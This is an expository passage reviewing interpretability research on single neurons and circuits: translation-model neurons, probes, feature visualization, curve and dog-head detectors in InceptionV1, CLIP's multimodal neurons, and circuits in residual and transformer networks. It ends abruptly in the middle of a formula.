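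Some edits also required values outside the range an LSTM can output, which is between −1 and 1 because h = o ⊙ tanh(c). The French example of a change from past to present used a value of −20, and the Chinese one used −50. Chinese verbs are not usually marked for tense, and the edit instead added an expression for an action in progress, so that "supported" became "is supporting". An edit with such an extreme value shows that the decoder is sensitive to the neuron in a meaningful way, but it is weak evidence of how much the neuron contributes to ordinary translations. The Spanish and Russian examples did not have this problem, because they reached the present tense with values of 0 and −1.

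In MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* (2019), Belinkov says that the team can trace individual neurons "in charge of" properties like gender and that intervening on them might reduce bias, though he calls the work "still a work in progress". A success rate of 21 percent with five neurons is weak support for his first claim.

### Ranking neurons with labels

Dalvi and colleagues compared the search across models with a method that uses labels from the start. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the translation model's activations. Such a classifier is known as a probe. Training minimised

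−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the probe's weights. The λ₁ term pushes most weights to zero, which singles out individual neurons. The λ₂ term makes the probe share its weight among neurons that carry similar information, so that it does not pick one of them arbitrarily. The researchers then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.

The number of neurons needed for a property, measured as how many made up a quarter of its total weight, varied widely. Names of months took only a couple of neurons and the end of a sentence fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. Properties shared by a small, closed set of words seem to be concentrated in fewer neurons than open categories.

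The neurons the probe ranks lowest contain much of the same information as those it ranks highest. A probe for English parts of speech was 93.5 percent accurate with all neurons, 89.1 percent when retrained on only the top tenth, and 80.6 percent when retrained on only the bottom tenth. Similarly, Donnelly and Roegiest found that a sentiment classifier did almost as well without the famous sentiment neuron.

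Dalvi and colleagues found that erasing the probe's top neurons from the translation model did more damage than erasing the bottom neurons in the cross-model ranking, but less than erasing the top neurons in that ranking. This makes sense because a neuron can be very informative about parts of speech without being central to translation. The two methods did agree on the most important position neurons, though. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) later applied the same kind of probe to transformers.

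### Encoded information and used information

A probe can show that the activations contain a property, but the network may never use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made this a central criticism of probe-based rankings, including the one Belinkov had helped develop. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a transformer trained on many languages, and treated each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector as a neuron. These numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, which are weaker candidates for concept neurons than LSTM units.

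They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second used a probe that models each neuron's values with a bell curve and adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the most helpful. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by how much their mean activation differs between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

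Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of a probe that uses only the top ones. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. In about half of their 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one type of probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than another did with its own best ranking. By giving the words random labels, they also found that part of the bell-curve probe's accuracy came from memorising which label goes with which word.

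To test which neurons M-BERT uses, they then changed the activations and looked at the word the model predicted. An edit succeeded if the word kept its dictionary form but changed the property, so "makes" could become "made" but not "prepared". Setting neurons to zero almost never worked. In the layers they tested, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the model's output. They instead shifted each chosen neuron by a multiple of the difference between the two means, up to eight times for the highest-ranked neuron. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons produced the intended change in 37 percent of predictions, while zeroing 50 produced it in none. An unchanged output after zeroing a group of neurons is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use them.

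The table gives results for the last layer, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. Each cell shows the share of predictions that changed as intended, followed by the number of neurons shifted.

| Property | Linear probe | Bell-curve probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
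| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The bell-curve method had generally given the most accurate probes but was the least effective for editing. The difference in means usually gave the least accurate probes but the most effective edits. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

The general point is sound, but this comparison favours the ranking without a probe. The edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and that ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. Editing its neurons therefore changes the activations more than editing the same number from another ranking, and would probably affect the output more even if the model used all the neurons equally. It also caused more errors unrelated to the property. A fairer test would make the total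 change the same size for every ranking.

The 2019 translation study already addresses part of the criticism. It ranks neurons across models without using a probe, and erasing the top neurons lowers BLEU, which shows that the decoder uses them. But the drop does not show what the decoder uses them for. A neuron that predicts parentheses might matter to translation for some other reason, and the researchers did not edit the parentheses or noun-phrase neurons to test this.

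The evidence is stronger for tense than for number, and weakest for gender. The researchers chose the tense neuron by how well it predicts tense, which is the step that Antverg and Belinkov distrust, but changing the neuron also changed the tense of the translation. This shows that the decoder can use the neuron for tense, but showing that the decoder needs it would require erasing that neuron alone and checking whether verbs lose their tense. Applying Antverg and Belinkov's stricter criterion would also have shown how often the edit kept the same verb.

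Editing can work without a concept neuron. In *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, Patel (2022) changed neuron activations in translation models to control the form of a sentence, such as whether it was active or passive. The edits were somewhat successful, although no individual neurons appeared to correspond to these differences in form.

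## How did Olah and colleagues test what a single vision neuron detects?

Olah and colleagues treated their description of each neuron as a hypothesis and tested it in up to seven ways, some of which used pictures drawn for the purpose. For *Zoom In*, they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which classifies ImageNet pictures. Network Dissection, by contrast, had scored every neuron in a layer with a single measure. A companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), sorted the neurons in the network's first five layers into groups, such as edge detectors and texture detectors.

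*Zoom In* makes three claims that Olah and colleagues call speculative and compare to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survive and one of which was badly wrong. The paper's first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The other two concern the connections between features and whether different networks learn the same features. In the researchers' experience, single neurons are usually understandable.

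Most researchers accept that neural networks detect edges, but many doubt that they detect ears or faces. Some thought that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, so an apparent dog neuron might respond only to fur. Olah and colleagues therefore began with curves, which fall somewhere between edges and faces and are easy to draw.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization computes a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out the method in *Feature Visualization*. It starts with random noise x and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly so as to raise the neuron's activation a:

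x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The derivative ∂a/∂x gives the effect of each pixel on the activation, and η sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. In a convolutional layer, a can be the activation at one position or over the whole feature map.

This procedure alone usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. To avoid this, researchers have to constrain the procedure. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also suppresses genuine edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also search only among pictures that a generator, such as a GAN, can produce. Those pictures look the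 most realistic, but it is hard to tell which features come from the neuron and which from the generator.

For most of their own pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 percent, over 2,560 steps. They also represented each picture as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, which further reduced the noise.

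Unlike collecting photographs, optimizing an image can separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If the photographs that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, researchers can't tell from them whether it responds to the dogs or the grass. Optimization pushes the image toward grass only if grass raises the activation.

One picture can still mislead. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, the method drew eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then computed several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different from each other:

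maximise Σ_i a(x_i) − λ Σ_(i≠j) similarity(x_i, x_j)

The constant λ sets how much the differences count. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had a texture like fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, supported the idea that the neuron detects this texture. Rewarding difference can also introduce details that have nothing to do with the neuron.

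### Seven tests of the curve detectors

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The table lists the seven tests that Olah and colleagues describe and, for each test, a result that would have been evidence against this interpretation.

| Test | Result for the curve detectors | What would have counted against the reading |
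|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The computed pictures show curves | Pictures of something else, or of several unrelated things |
| Dataset examples | The ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron most have curves at the expected orientation | Strong activations on pictures without curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neurons near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly | Equally strong activations for lines or corners |
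| Rotation | As a picture turns, one neuron's activation falls and the next one's rises | Neurons that respond to different shapes, not to one shape at different angles |
| How the neuron is built | The main weights come from detectors of lines and simpler curves | Large weights from neurons that detect something unrelated |
| How later layers use it | It feeds neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Later neurons that have nothing to do with curves |
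| Handwritten replacement | Neurons with weights set by hand respond much like the originals | A replacement that follows the supposed method but does not detect curves |

The tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. A drawing of a bare arc is enough to activate neuron 379, in some cases to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. But many of the ImageNet pictures that most activate it show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock neuron. Neuron 406 in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

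In a longer study of the curve detectors, the same group tested the neurons on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. The researchers interpret these edges as curves of infinite radius. When the researchers gradually rounded off the corner of an angle, activations rose, as expected if the neurons detect curves rather than any shape with suitably oriented edges.

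Barely visible changes to a curve in the drawings could alter an activation by several standard deviations, so these detectors are fragile. The drawings also showed that the neurons respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which makes "curve detector" a good but incomplete description. The researchers had no firm explanation for this response, but it may be because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim.

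The researchers rotated images of curves to test whether the neurons form a family. Each neuron's activation peaked at its own orientation and fell away on either side, as the next neuron's activation rose. The family has gaps, including two large ones, which the researchers attribute partly to other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations. Later researchers broke the activations of InceptionV1's early layers into learned features and found more curve detectors that do not appear as single neurons. This is consistent with the claim that features are directions, but it also shows that a close study of the neurons can miss some features.

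The last three tests examine the weights. In the final one, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by hand. These responded to drawn curves much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

None of the seven tests ablates a neuron, so they leave open how much the classifier's final answers depend on the curve detectors.

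### Weak activations

Strong activations are rare, so a neuron could detect curves when it is strongly active and respond to something else the rest of the time. Many of the units that La Rosa and colleagues studied respond to different things at different activation levels.

To check what neuron 379 detects, one of the researchers labelled more than 800 pictures without seeing the activations. The neuron is active in only about 11 percent of cases, so he drew equal numbers of pictures from each range of activation. He sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different orientation, and pictures without curves. Pictures that activated the neuron strongly almost always contained curves. At weaker activations, the curves were flatter, interrupted or slightly turned, and pictures without curves were more common.

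The researchers weighted each activation by its size so that the many cases where the neuron is barely active would not count too heavily. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9 percent of cases and 500 in 0.2 percent. The weak activations are 45 times as common as the strong ones, but they contribute slightly less to the neuron's average activation (0.9 versus 1.0). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of neuron 379's activation.

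That leaves 45 percent for pictures in which the researcher saw no suitable curve. The group attributes this to labelling errors and noisy pictures. To find curves he might have missed, they computed which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to each activation, then used feature visualization to draw what those neurons detect. Many of the drawings showed faint curves. This is suggestive but partly circular, because some of the contributing neurons detect lines and curves themselves, so the method would draw a curve even where one of them had responded by mistake. Asking several people to look for the supposed curves in the original pictures would be a better check.

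Olah and colleagues claim only that any stimuli other than curves that activate these neurons must be rare or cause weaker activations. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that the neurons represent only curves.

### High-low frequency detectors and a dog-head neuron

A researcher might expect to find curve detectors, which makes it easier to see curves where there are none. Fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a are less intuitive. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as detecting fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Photographs that activate one of them include a hummingbird's head feathers and the mesh of a microphone, often against a blurred background.

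These neurons respond to changes in the level of detail even where no object ends, so they are not boundary detectors themselves. They do seem to help later neurons find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight take part in boundary detection.

To test whether the neurons detect borders between fine and coarse patterns, the researchers drew images with two different frequencies (the number of stripes in a given distance). They varied the orientation of the border and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle. Feature visualizations that were rewarded for differing from one another always kept the contrast between fine and coarse. They also showed green and magenta on the fine side. The article attributes this to earlier neurons that respond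 slightly to bright green and magenta, so the colours may be only a side effect of how the network detects fine detail.

Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that brains might contain similar neurons. The Bernstein Network, an organisation for computational neuroscience, has since described newly discovered visual neurons that respond to two neighbouring parts of a picture and prefer a different frequency in each. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University says in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* that such signals are needed to separate an object from its background. The resemblance is limited, because in one of the two parts the neurons respond only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the mouth and nose of a face.

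The third example in *Zoom In* is a neuron in a later layer that seems to detect dog heads facing in any direction. Its feature visualization has impossible geometry but recognisable parts of a dog's head, and the photographs that activate it also support this interpretation. Synthetic tests are harder than for curves because a dog's head can't be described by a few properties, like a curve's orientation and radius, that a program can vary one at a time. Olah and colleagues propose rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles.

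Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization and photographs together to be strong evidence. For this neuron, though, the two tests may not distinguish a head from its fur, which the first visualization of unit 143 made easy to confuse. Pictures of fur without a head, and of heads without fur, would test this. The weights provide some evidence that the neuron detects heads, because the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads separately before combining them, which it would not need to do to detect fur. They also reported that removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the classifier to mislabel animals facing right.

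### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues extended this research to CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that some neurons in CLIP's image-reading part respond to the same theme in different forms. The best known is the Spider-Man neuron. According to OpenAI, it responds to the comic-book character in costume or as a drawing, to a picture of a spider, and to a picture of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had earlier found a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

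The group reports that most of the neurons it examined in CLIP were easy to interpret. It found neurons for emotions, famous people, regions of the world and styles of art. Some neurons had offensive or harmful associations. For example, a "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism.

These neurons are harder to describe exactly than the curve detectors. Spiders and Spider-Man share a name and a theme but look very different. One could describe the neuron that responds to both as representing a single broad concept or several related ones, and no picture would settle which is right. Calling a neuron "multimodal" therefore does not mean that it responds to only one thing.

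Many abilities also have no matching neuron. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood it shows, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The ability also didn't seem to break down neatly into concepts like "California" and "city". They suspect that the information is encoded as a direction in the model's activations or as a more complicated structure.

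If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on a picture should push the network's classification towards the object. The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to rows of dollar signs, and activating it with dollar signs led CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also labelled an apple as an iPod after someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. These are called typographic attacks, and they need only a pen and paper.

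A successful prediction of this kind is good evidence that the responses to text affect CLIP's answers. It is weaker evidence about any particular neuron, because writing on a picture changes many activations at once. CLIP may also have detected the apple despite choosing the wrong label, because these tests made it choose from a fixed list that didn't include "an apple with a sign on it". More careful wording of the options greatly reduces the errors. Written words can also improve accuracy. In one test, adding the correct class name to every CIFAR-10 picture raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37 to 100 percent.

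### Are the visualizations reliable?

*Feature Visualization*, a critique by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that researchers kept adjusting the method until its pictures made sense to people. Neurons often respond strongly to fine patterns that people can hardly see, and many of the adjustments aim to remove these patterns from the pictures. If the patterns also affect how a neuron responds to photographs, a visualization without them leaves out part of what the neuron detects.

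In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what activates a neuron. They showed participants either visualizations of a neuron or photographs that strongly activate it, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with visualizations and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

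This task may favour photographs, because they resemble other photographs, and people may succeed at it without knowing what causes the activation. Someone who thought neuron 379 detected clocks would still predict its response to clocks correctly. But visualizations helped only slightly more than photographs and other alternatives when researchers tested causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked participants which of two patches of a picture would change the activation more if covered. Participants were right 68 percent of the time with visualizations, 66 to 67 percent with alternatives such as photographs, and 60 percent with no help.

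InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) may also have been a fortunate choice of network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran similar tests on nine image networks and found that none of the newer ones was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1.

A visualization can even be entirely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a neuron behaves normally on photographs but its visualization shows an unrelated picture they chose. This works because optimized pictures differ from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. Someone has to build such a network deliberately, but the researchers also found that ordinary networks process visualizations very differently from photographs, so a visualization may reveal little about how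 a neuron behaves on normal inputs.

These results weaken the earlier conclusions about curve detectors less than some others, because the curve detectors also passed tests with drawings and rotated photographs, which do not depend on feature visualization. The evidence for the dog-head neuron and many CLIP neurons relies more on visualizations, although the researchers checked them against photographs.

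Newer image generators can produce test pictures of concepts that are hard to draw. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first keep only neurons whose highest activations are well above their median activation. They group the pictures that activate each neuron most and use CLIP to propose concepts for each group. They then generate new pictures of each concept and measure the share that strongly activates the neuron. For neuron 162 in a late layer of a ResNet-18, this share was 98 percent for "curly dense coat" but only 26 percent for "small round beards", so they rejected the second label.

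On a ResNet-50, the concepts that Ji and colleagues found activated their neurons 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method and 45 percent for Network Dissection. The comparison favours their method because it discards concepts that fail the same test used to score it. A concept can also pass the test because of something else that appears with it in the images, a problem that photographs share. A generator prompted for a curly dense coat will probably draw a whole dog, and the neuron may be responding to another part of it. Controlling for this would require pictures that differ only in the coat, as the curve drawings differed only in orientation or radius.

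## How are neurons joined into circuits in a vision model?

Weights join each neuron to the neurons in the next layer, and in a few cases researchers have used those weights to work out how a network detects a curve or a dog's head. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Their second claim is that people can study and understand circuits in general as rigorously as they can features. The circuits in the paper often have fewer than a dozen features.

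A circuit describes how the network computes a neuron's response and which later neurons use it, while a label such as "dog head" describes only what the neuron responds to. Two neurons could both fit that label even if one requires the snout to be in front of the eyes and the other responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The difference would show in their weights, because each weight applies to one position, but it would hardly show in their responses to photographs, where dogs have their snouts in the right place.

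Tracing circuits could also explain what forcing units on and off does not, such as why the church generator's door units draw no door in the sky. If the generator specifically blocks doors there, units active in the sky should have large negative weights to the later units that draw doors. Otherwise, the door-drawing units may need positive input from wall units, which are inactive in the sky.

### Reading the weights between two neurons

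In a convolutional layer, neuron j at position (x, y) adds up the activations of earlier neurons within a small window:

a_j(x, y) = max(0, Σ_i Σ_(u,v) w_ij(u, v) · a_i(x + u, y + v) + b_j)

In a 5 × 5 window, u and v each run from −2 to 2, so 25 weights connect any pair of neurons. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. The table shows an invented example in which the earlier neuron detects short arches.

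| | 2 left | 1 left | Centre | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 up | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 down | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weights form an arch. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 10 at each of the five positions along this arch, it adds 10 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 13 to the later neuron's sum. The same five activations in a straight row across the centre would add only 8, and one row lower they would subtract 3. The later neuron therefore responds more strongly to short arches arranged in a longer arch than to short arches in a straight row.

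Such a grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons detect. The first layer is easier because its inputs are the colours of the pixels, but researchers had rarely looked at the weights of later layers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses each neuron's feature visualization as its name, much as a programmer reverse-engineering a compiled program has to invent names for its variables.

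Many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, receive their input through a bottleneck. A 1 × 1 convolution first reduces the previous layer to a smaller number of neurons, and a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 convolution then combines those. The bottleneck neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights:

w_ij(u, v) = Σ_k p_ik · q_kj(u, v)

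Here p_ik is the weight from the earlier neuron i to bottleneck neuron k, and q_kj is the weight from k to the later neuron j. The product ignores the step in which each bottleneck neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose there is only one bottleneck neuron, with p = −2 and q = 0.5. The product is −1, so by this measure an activation of 10 in neuron i would lower neuron j's sum by 10. But if nothing else excites the bottleneck neuron, its sum is −20, its activation is zero, and neuron i has no effect on neuron j.

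Multiplying weights can also hide a real connection. Voss and colleagues describe a boundary detector that receives input from high-low frequency detectors facing in both directions. A fine-detail neuron two layers before the boundary detector excites the frequency detectors that face one way and inhibits those that face the other. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the neuron seems to have no influence on the boundary detector, but it can have a strong influence when the network processes an actual picture. In such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest computing the neuron's effect for particular pictures.

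### The curve circuit

The curve detectors in layer mixed3b get their main input from line detectors and from simpler "early" curve detectors. When an early detector and a full one have the same orientation, the weights between them follow the pattern in the invented table, positive along a curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The full detector responds when the early detector detects a matching piece of curve at each point along that curve.

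When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. This probably helps the network tell an arch from a bowl. Both are nearly horizontal in the middle, so a detector that relied only on horizontal lines there would confuse them.

If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are larger on the side of the curve where the two match better. The pattern of weights also rotates from one full detector to the next, following the orientation each one detects. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. A researcher who understands one of the ten curve detectors therefore largely understands the other nine.

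### The dog-head circuit

InceptionV1 has a dog-head circuit that spans four layers. Over three of them, the circuit has two mirrored paths, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, the neurons in one path inhibit those in the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit receive positive input from both paths and respond to heads facing either way.

A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at some position. Then

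L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), and D = L + R = |l − r|

With l = 8 and r = 1, the final neuron D has an activation of 7, as it does for the mirror image. For a jumble of parts that fits both directions equally well, with l = r = 5, its activation is zero. D is therefore active when there is evidence for one direction but not both, which is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). In the real circuit, the evidence for the two directions would not cancel so exactly, because parts of heads also influence the final neurons by more direct routes.

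The weights also depend on position. A neuron for a left-facing head with a neck, for example, responds to the head only if it is on the left. In the final step, the positive weights from the two paths extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this arrangement, since the network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any order, regardless of direction.

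One test of this circuit is the ablation mentioned earlier, in which the classifier mislabelled animals facing right after losing its detector for right-facing heads and necks. Olah (2020), in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, presents it as evidence that the group was not fooling itself. The result shows that the classifier relies on the neuron, but it does not test the inhibition between the paths, because any network with a separate neuron for right-facing heads might fail in the same way. Setting only the negative weights between the paths to zero would test the inhibition. If the paths do inhibit each other, the neurons for left-facing heads should then start to respond to right-facing ones.

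### Circuit motifs

Olah and colleagues noticed the same patterns in several circuits and call them motifs, a term from systems biology. Equivariance is one motif, and another is "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several versions of a thing separately and then combines them, as it does for dog heads. The researchers suspect that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it.

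Regularity in the weights can make a circuit much simpler to describe. Voss and colleagues factorised the weights from earlier neurons to six high-low frequency detectors, and found that two groups of those neurons accounted for much of the result, one for fine patterns and one for coarse. The six detectors mostly combine these two groups in different spatial arrangements.

### A curve detector built by hand

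The researchers tested their understanding of the curve circuit by building one themselves. Olah wrote a first version, and Nick Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. According to Olah, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying any from InceptionV1.

The first layer of the handmade network contains Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes at a particular angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and those feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron receives positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes placed along its own shape. The program repeats every design at many orientations, so nobody had to choose the network's roughly 50,000 weights one by one.

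The handmade neurons' success on drawn curves shows that the recipe is enough to detect curves. If the researchers had misread the weights, for instance by mistaking inhibition for excitation, the handmade neurons would probably have responded to the wrong shapes. But a simple recipe should do best on drawn curves. The neurons' weaker results on colour and texture suggest that the recipe omits connections in InceptionV1 that matter for photographs. Replacing the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones, and measuring how much accuracy the classifier keeps, would test more directly how much these connections matter.

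### The small weights

Researchers usually study only a neuron's largest weights. Every neuron also has a long tail of smaller ones, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many of them, even for the curve detectors. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much these smaller weights matter.

Many small connections could together affect a neuron more than a few large ones. Suppose five large connections each add 1 to a neuron's sum, and 400 small ones each add or subtract 0.02. If the signs of the small contributions are random, they typically add up to about 0.02 × √400 = 0.4, which is minor compared with 5. But if they all have the same sign on some kind of picture, they add up to 8. The size of each weight alone doesn't show which case applies.

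Some of the tail may also belong to features that no single neuron represents. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Gorton found that at least some neurons that had made no sense before contribute to interpretable features. Weights that look like noise when read neuron by neuron could therefore be parts of a meaningful connection.

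Removing weights is one way to test their importance. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) prunes a network to the weights needed to preserve one unit's activations on chosen images. For an AlexNet unit that seems to detect concentric circles, pruning for corners of different angles left separable sets of weights. In a control on another unit, pruning for two random halves of a mixed set of images left sets of weights that overlapped heavily. So a weight may be unnecessary for one kind of input but necessary for another, and a researcher who tests a circuit on only a few kinds of input may wrongly dismiss that weight.

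The worry is greater for anyone who wants assurance about a network's behaviour, because an explanation of 95 percent of the weights could miss something important in the other 5 percent. One test is to rebuild the network using only the parts that are understood and measure how much its performance drops. A large drop would show that the explanation is incomplete, but a small average drop would not rule out rare behaviour that the test pictures do not trigger.

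### Tidy examples and slow work

Curves and dog heads are convenient to study because both come in rotated or mirrored versions, and this symmetry makes the patterns in their weights easier to recognise. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The group therefore understood a much smaller share of the later layers, and the published circuits may not be typical of those layers.

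The group partly answered the charge of cherry-picking by publishing an online tour of the first five layers, where readers can click on a neuron to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction. Olah and colleagues also point out that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. These replies address whether a particular circuit is real, but they don't show that most of the network consists of circuits this clear.

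Analysing circuits by hand is also laborious. InceptionV1 is small by current standards, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis impractical for large models. It searches automatically for a separate circuit for each concept, whereas earlier automated work had produced a single circuit from a few example pictures.

Automation is also harder for pictures than for text. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that visual features are often hard to put into words and that a picture has many more tokens than the short sentences used in most language-model studies. Researchers can also study language models on a well-defined task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, but vision models often have no such task to isolate.

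### Residual networks

InceptionV1 has no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In networks that have them, each block adds to a running sum. Some critics think these networks probably adjust the data gradually over many layers rather than combining wheel and window detectors into car detectors. If they are right, a circuit of distinct parts would be a poor description of such networks.

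Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, offers a partial reply. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, each block adds its input to its computed output, channel by channel, and replaces negative results with zero:

Post_c = max(0, In_c + Pre_c)

In_c is channel c of the block's input, and Pre_c is the same channel of what the block computes. Longon found channels in which In_c seems to detect a small version of a feature, such as a spotted texture, and Pre_c seems to detect a larger version. Their sum then responds to both sizes. This resembles the union of left-facing and right-facing heads, except that the two versions differ in size instead of direction.

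To find these channels, Longon computed feature visualizations for In_c and Pre_c. A channel passed if enlarging the In_c visualization raised the activation of Pre_c, and if Post_c's activations on the two original visualizations were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the blocks, about 18 percent of channels passed (23 in one and 46 in the other). In most blocks, few or none did.

He then replaced the passing channels in each of these two blocks with their mean activations and measured accuracy on ImageNet pictures enlarged by various amounts. For comparison, he did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen channels that had not passed. Relative to replacing the random channels, replacing the passing ones reduced accuracy more on enlarged pictures than on normal ones. The effect was consistent but small, and Longon calls the findings tentative. His criteria also rely only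 on feature visualizations, not photographs.

So at least some residual sums have a function that people can describe. However, Longon did not examine the weights that produce the small and large versions. He notes that if the two versions are really the same feature, their weights should also be scaled copies of each other.

### Vision transformers

Research on circuits in language models mostly traces connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, while research on vision models has focused on neurons, channels and features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) says it is an open question whether tracing connections between components can recover faithful circuits in vision models, and studies this question in vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens.

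Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, stay closer to the original idea of reading weights. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a transformer's MLP layers using a small number of active learned features. A feature s found at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of later ones. The raw weight from s to a later feature t is

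w_(s→t) = (Σ_l d_(s,l)) · e_t

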